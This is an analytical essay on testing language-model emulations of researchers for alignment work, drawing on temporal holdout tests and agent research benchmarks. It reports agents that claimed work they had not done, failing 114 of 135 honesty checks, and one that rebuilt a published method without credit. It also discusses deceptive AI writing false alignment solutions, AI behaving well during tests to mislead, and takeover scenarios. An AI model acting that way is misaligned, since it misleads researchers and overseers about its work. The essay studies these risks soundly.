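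This test was usable only for a short time. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and by the time Epoch AI published its results in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had already learned the method. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning its source. It also searched the starting code for "SDPO". Testers can still use older models, but each new generation will need a newer target.

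Astra and Fable 5.1 still fell short of SDPO's published performance, and so did Fable 5 when the team gave it the paper. At least part of the gap therefore comes from difficulty implementing an idea, so the 15% does not measure how close Sol came to thinking of SDPO.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jaffe and Sherburn, whose best model got the same results as the best human expert with less than half the computing time. But their experts worked on the same set problems as the models, whereas Epoch AI compared its agents with a method that had already succeeded, leaving out the researchers who tried to improve training and failed. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a separate agent write the code, which would have removed some of the difficulty that Epoch AI's agents faced. Epoch AI didn't test their best model, Opus 5.5.

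### Answering a question the authors had already studied

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even less to start from. They took the central question of each of two unpublished papers, had an agent write its own paper on it, and asked the original authors to review the result. The first question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

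The agents ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, more money for GPUs, and full web access. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The most encouraging result for emulation is that both sets of authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. This is an informal judgement by people who knew they were reading an AI's work, and the agents had received the question. Still, a test against the finished papers might have missed the similarity, because researchers often leave out their early approaches. This gives a tester another reason to ask Okello for her drafts.

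The agents went wrong when their first ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

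Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but it ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution.

Two questions can't represent all of AI research, and the reviewers might have preferred their own approach to an equally good alternative. The team discloses that some of its leading members doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the study's design. These biases probably don't explain the low scores, since the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either. Models have since improved. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have risen much more slowly.

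A larger and newer test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the check for honesty, often because they described work that the agent hadn't done.

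A single failed item was enough to fail the honesty check on a paper. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the agents. It passed on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Opus 5.5. The other six agents never passed.

### Turning these into tests of one researcher

The tests measure different things, and only the masked papers measure resemblance to what researchers did.

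| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Masked papers | The main finding | Proposing the authors' other experiments |
| Owen and Bye | Code and an existing method | Matching the human method's performance |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A paper that the original authors would accept |
| Lee and colleagues | A paper, its code and a direction | Meeting all of the scientist's conditions |

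An agent could match SDPO's performance with a completely different method, or answer the question about personas in a way the original researchers never considered. Either would be good research but poor emulation. Conversely, an emulation of Okello could choose the project she chose and then fail to carry it out. The agents' poor results on whole projects therefore don't show that emulation is impossible, though they do make it less likely that an emulation working alone for a week would be useful.

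Masking would be easy to adapt. The tester could show the main finding of Okello's next paper to both her emulation and the field model, let each propose ten follow-ups, and count how many of her other experiments each one proposed. This would also produce more data from a short career, since the four safety papers contained 36 hidden claims. But claims from the same paper are not independent. Five of the seven in the hardest paper depended on thinking of inoculation prompting, so an emulation that thought of it might have gained several points at once. The tester should therefore compare the two models paper by paper rather than treat each claim as a separate test.

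This version still reveals Okello's choice of project. The directions that Lee and colleagues collected could help avoid that, because each is a scientist's own idea for following up their work. A tester could hide the directions, build a model from each scientist's earlier papers and ask it what the scientist would propose. Fifteen directions from ten people would make a small test, and a project that someone suggests for a benchmark may not be one they would spend a year on. The tester would also need models trained before October 2026, when the directions became public.

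## Does predicting the next paper show fidelity on problems nobody has faced?

If an emulation predicted Okello's next papers well, that would be weak evidence that it can be trusted on problems nobody has faced. Most researchers' next papers are similar to their last ones, so a model can predict many of them without learning how the person handles unfamiliar problems. Predicting pivots would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have tested an emulation on them.

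### The hidden premise

Anyone who treats a good test score as a reason to use an emulation is reasoning roughly like this:

1. From what Okello had written by the end of 2022, the emulation predicted much of her work in 2023 and 2024.
2. The step from her old problems to those of 2023 and 2024 resembles the step from today's problems to unprecedented ones.
3. So the emulation will also produce what Okello would produce on an unprecedented problem.

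The test supports only the first claim. The second is easy to leave unstated, and it may well be false. When Okello tried her English probes on other languages, she applied a familiar tool to slightly different sentences. An unprecedented problem might be how to tell whether an AI system is honest when no person can follow its reasoning. Neither she nor anyone she has read has experience with such a system.

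Existing tests cover only short steps ahead, such as the roughly three months past each cutoff in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* *The Alien Space of Science* comes closer to testing predictions of work that doesn't exist. In one version of its test, the targets are sets of three concepts that an author has used in different papers but never together. The model sees the author's other concepts and has to judge whether the combination is within the author's reach. It did better on these combinations than on real withheld papers. But being able to reach an idea doesn't mean an author would choose it, and nobody knows whether these authors would ever pursue the combinations.

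### How an unfaithful model can pass

A model that only predicts "more probes" already gets two of Okello's three topics right. Events after the cutoff make this model look even better compared with the emulation. Between 2022 and 2024, Okello read other people's new papers, answered referees and saw her own probes fail on negation. None of this was in the emulation's training data, so it will do best on the papers that these events influenced least, which are likely to be the ones that continue her old work.

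A temporal holdout test can also fail to detect memorisation. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer trials will run to completion. Every model could name most of the trials by their registry number, including the most recent ones, even though comparing scores on older and newer trials had suggested that the models weren't relying on memory.

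A model may predict new data well without having learned the process behind them, like the orbit model that got the forces wrong. Vafa and colleagues tested for this by giving models a few examples of a new task and studying how they extrapolated from them. Models that did better on these tests also did better when fine-tuned for tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. A tester could try something similar by asking Okello which of five biology research proposals she would fund, and why, then having the emulation use her answers to predict her choices among twenty more.

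### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth considers simulating alignment researchers the best of the simple proposals for solving alignment, but thinks it will work mainly if the problem is already close to being solved.

The argument starts with asking a model for a post by Wentworth from 2050. If Wentworth keeps repeating the same ideas until then, a model could write the post, but nobody would need it. If the post contains something new, the model has to generalise far beyond its training text, and it may fail. A model that generalises extremely well may instead predict that AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AI would publish under Wentworth's name. Nobody knows how much room there is between too little generalisation and too much.

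Wentworth also measures this in bits. Suppose a very capable model calculates that humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding an AI takeover. A user who wants research from a world that avoids it is asking for an outcome with 5 bits of improbability. If the chance is one in a million, the outcome has about 20 bits. In that case, the most likely worlds without a takeover may be ones where a nuclear war or an asteroid ended AI research, and those worlds would not produce much alignment research either.

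One commenter objected that an improbable request can still be easy. If all sequences of 20 rainy or sunny days are equally likely, each has a probability of about one in a million, but a model could easily continue a story set in that weather. For the same reason, the number of bits in Okello's abstract doesn't measure how far the paper is from her earlier work.

Wentworth also distinguishes predicting researchers from simulating them. Supporters of emulation want to know what researchers would discover if they worked undisturbed for decades in a safe world. A prompt can describe such a world, but all the training text comes from this one. Wentworth therefore expects the model to write what somebody today imagines those researchers would write. A commenter thought good enough prompts could overcome this limitation, since models also learn from fiction and historical texts, but Wentworth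 disagreed.

A test on Okello's papers from 2023 and 2024 can show whether the emulation generalises enough to predict two years ahead. It provides little evidence about a request for 2050, so it can't settle this dispute.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe two other ways a request for future research could go wrong. The model may not predict the future at all, or it may write what a person today would write if they were pretending to be in 2050. The team found hints of this in OpenAI's models of the time. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the present even when the prompt gave a future date. A related model often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, since the model might reject an article dated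 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

Training on text in date order might fix this, because the model would always be predicting text newer than anything it had seen. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that nearly all of these predictions would cover very short intervals. A model that has learned to predict the next day's text may not be able to predict text from ten years ahead, so training in date order relies on the same hidden premise as the test.

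The other danger is that the model predicts the work of an AI instead of a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 they would have been computers. Similarly, a model asked for unusually good research may infer that an AI wrote the research. One model they tried ended an article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it.

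This becomes dangerous if the AI is trying to deceive people. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that Okello will publish a complete solution to alignment next year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI already exists and will publish a false solution under her name. When a user asks for Okello's complete solution, the deceptive AI is ten times as likely as Okello to be the author, so about 91% of the model's answers would imitate the deceptive AI.

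The test on Okello's past papers would not reveal this problem. A paper about probes in other languages is something she might well write, so a request for one gives the model no evidence that the author is someone else. The problem appears only when the user asks for something she is very unlikely to produce.

A vintage model, trained only on text from before powerful AI existed, would help because it would be less likely to predict what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training only on past text and predicting no further than the present, but they warn that this limits the training data and what users can ask for.

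### Years of learning

The real Okello also keeps learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a language model can imitate what a person knows now but not the process by which they learn. By this argument, a model can imitate "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying an introductory subject covered in its training data, but not Joe spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

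In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard new problems in the subject. A student must understand matrices before eigenvectors, and their brain changes as they learn. The model's parameters stay fixed, and it has only a limited number of processing steps for each token, so it has to make sense of the whole subject from scratch every time.

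One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that training could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of a textbook the model can't understand. Another commenter pointed to new methods that quickly turn a document into an update to the model's parameters, like the low-rank updates used in fine-tuning. Byrnes doesn't think these methods amount to the kind of learning people do, but he leaves open whether a system that keeps retraining itself could learn that way.

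Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would itself be a kind of temporal holdout test. To support the prediction, Byrnes said in March 2026 that mathematicians seem to agree that language models have not come up with useful new concepts. The AI system that disproved Erdős's conjecture two months later introduced some small new abstractions. This weakens the argument, but introducing small abstractions is still far from building a field over several years.

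If Byrnes is right, a two-year test could be misleading, because in 2024 Okello still thought much as she did in 2022. An emulation might pass that test and then fall further behind her each year. A tester could check for this by using the same emulation to predict her work two, four and six years after the cutoff.

### Short steps, checked by the real person

There is also a good case that the test is relevant, because the questions in the target work were once new to Okello. When she pivoted to tracing bad behaviour back to training documents, she had no earlier papers of her own to extend. Pivots range from a new method to a new field. If an emulation stayed accurate as the pivots got larger, the hidden premise would become more plausible, though the step to an unprecedented problem would still be untested.

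An emulation may not need to predict far ahead anyway. One commenter on Wentworth's post proposed a simulated researcher who wakes up repeatedly on the same date, with a written record of their previous work but no memory of it. The model would then not have to predict a distant year, and the real researcher could occasionally check whether its predictions were still on track. Another commenter preferred to have thousands of copies of today's researchers suggest ideas in parallel and pass the promising ones to people. Wentworth also advises starting with dates in the near future and reading the results before going further.

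Checks matter because small errors add up. Suppose each month of simulated work has a 95% chance of staying close to what Okello would do. Without checks, the chance that every month stayed close is 54% after one year and 29% after two. If she reads and corrects each month's work, most errors can't carry over to the next month.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model fed its own output may infer that an AI produced it, because a year of research is unlikely to appear overnight. Running many short simulations in parallel avoids this problem but creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each simulation had an independent 1% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, a user should expect one such result in every hundred.

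If Okello checks the work, publishes it and says how she produced it, the next prompt can contain a true history instead of an implausible one. The emulation could then work no faster than she could read, which would lose much of the speed that makes emulation attractive. But a test of one-month predictions would be directly relevant to how people used it.

### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a pass should change a tester's mind. Call an emulation faithful if it has learned how Okello chooses and approaches problems, not just her favourite subjects. Suppose the tester starts with a 30% belief that hers is faithful. Faithful emulations pass the test 80% of the time, and unfaithful ones pass 50% of the time by predicting more of the same. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a pass is

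(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41.

Out of 100 such emulations, 24 faithful and 35 unfaithful ones would pass, so only 41% of those that passed would be faithful.

A test that uses only pivots is harder for everyone. Suppose faithful emulations pass it 50% of the time and unfaithful ones 10%.

| Test | Faithful ones pass | Unfaithful ones pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
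|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Pivots only | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |

With these figures, the pivot test gives much stronger evidence when an emulation passes. The ordinary test gives slightly stronger evidence when one fails, because most faithful emulations would pass it. So it makes sense to run the ordinary test first and drop any emulation that does badly.

The result depends heavily on how often unfaithful models pass. If leaks allowed 30% of them to pass the pivot test, a pass would raise the belief only to 42%. The tester can estimate this rate by giving the same test to the field model and to emulations of Okello's colleagues, none of which should be faithful to her. The pass rate for faithful emulations is harder to estimate, because nobody has an emulation known to be faithful. Okello's own forecast of her work, recorded in a prospective test, may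 be the best substitute.

These figures leave out the hidden premise that a model faithful on pivots would also be faithful on unprecedented problems. Suppose the tester gives that premise a 50% chance. After a pass on the pivot test, the tester would be 34% confident (half of 68%) that this emulation is faithful on both. Testing on more papers of the same kind could raise the 68%, but it would do little to raise the 50%.

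### Accuracy by distance

A single average score hides what a user most needs to know, which is how quickly the emulation gets worse as the work becomes less familiar. The tester should instead report accuracy by distance:

1. Measure how far each target paper is from the researcher's earlier work, for example by subtracting from 1 the cosine between its embedding and that of their closest earlier paper. The embedding model should have the same cutoff date as the emulation.
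2. Sort the papers into groups by distance.
3. Report the emulation's lead over the field baseline in each group.
4. Report the time since the cutoff separately. A 2030 paper about probes could be closer to Okello's old work than a 2023 paper on a new subject.

One researcher has too few papers for this, so the tester would need to pool papers from many researchers. The table gives invented results for 50 researchers with three papers each.

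| Distance from earlier work | Papers | Field baseline right | Emulation right | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 90 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Middle | 40 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Far | 20 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

On average, the emulation leads the baseline by about 15 points, but the lead halves from each group to the next. If that continued, the lead would be 2.5 points for work one step further away. A straight line fitted to the same three leads would instead put the emulation about 3 points behind. The data can't show which projection is right, because the lead in the last group comes from a single paper.

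The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests a similar kind of extrapolation in an essay on automating alignment research. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a top alignment researcher and trusting it where nobody can check its work. Carlsmith calls whether this would work "a very open question", but one that experiments on the model's behaviour could help answer. The method fails if an AI deliberately behaves well during tests to mislead people.

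Experiments on ordinary test questions give reason to be careful about extending such a curve. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions from six collections by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher is right 73% of the time. The team divided each collection into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before training.

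Earlier studies reached different conclusions about this. In 2024, for example, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Answering questions with known answers is also very different from choosing a research project. Still, the results of Kordi and colleagues suggest that an emulation could do well on nearby problems but worse than a general model on distant ones.

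They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, were often only weakly related to which problems were hard for language models. A pivot that looks large to Okello's colleagues may therefore be easy for a model to predict, and one that looks small may be hard. The tester could rate the difficulty of each target paper by how well other models predict it. Using the emulation's own failures would not work, because its accuracy would then fall with difficulty by definition.

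### When nobody can check the answer

An emulation's fidelity matters most when its users have no other way to judge its work. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they check whether a number, such as a model's loss, improves. In most sciences, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, but they keep correcting those judgments with new data and mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right.

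Okello's study of probes in other languages is ordinary science. If her emulation proposed the wrong method, the experiment would probably expose the mistake, and a good proposal would be useful no matter who made it. General relativity, the target of the Einstein test, isn't conceptual in this sense either, because astronomers could check its predictions. An argument that a new AI system will be safe to release is different, because the evidence that would settle it may come only after the release, when it could be too late.

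Alignment needs both experimental and conceptual research, and Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the experimental kind. Automated researchers could run experiments on how models generalise, which could help people decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. An emulation of Okello could likewise start with experiments and then move on to arguments that nobody can test.

A temporal holdout test can still cover conceptual work, because it measures whether the emulation's argument resembles Okello's, not whether the argument is right. Her old blog posts about how AI might go wrong are suitable targets even if nobody knows which are correct. But a perfect score would show only that the emulation shares her judgement, including any mistakes.

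Some questions may have no correct answer apart from what people would accept after careful thought. Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. People recognise obvious cases, but a very capable AI could often predict how someone would respond to each way of putting a question, and would then have to decide which ways were fair. It could not simply ask the person, because the wording of that question might also determine the answer.

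Fidelity could be especially valuable here, because the aim is to extend a human concept as people would. It is also harder to confirm than in other conceptual work. Forecasters can learn from shorter-term forecasts that have already come true or failed. Carlsmith points out that in ethics, people can see how opinions changed over time but not whether the new opinions were better.

A tester can still ask a living researcher a new question. Okello could write down her answer to an invented case of manipulation before seeing the emulation's answer, and other people could then judge how closely the answers agree. This would directly test the emulation on a question she had never considered, but it only works for questions she can understand and answer in the time she has.
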